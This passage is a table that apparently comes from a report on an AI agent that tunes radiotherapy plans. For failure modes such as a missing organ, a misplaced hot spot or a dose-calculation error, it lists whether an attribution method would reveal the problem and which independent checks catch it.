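| Organ missing from the score | No, if the organ has no curve. If it has one, consistently low credit might be a clue | Staff compare the score with the clinic's full list of criteria, and software checks the final plan against that list |
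| Unfamiliar anatomy | Occasionally, as an unusual pattern | Commissioning on difficult cases, and a check of the anatomy before planning |
| Misplaced hot spot | No, because plans with equal curves get equal attributions | Review of the dose map, or software that checks where the hot spots are |
| Dose-calculation error | No, because the agent receives the wrong doses | Independent dose calculation and measurement in a phantom |
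| Agent keeps adjusting the wrong organ | Possibly, by showing which curve it is responding to | The log of tuning steps, followed by a test with altered curves |
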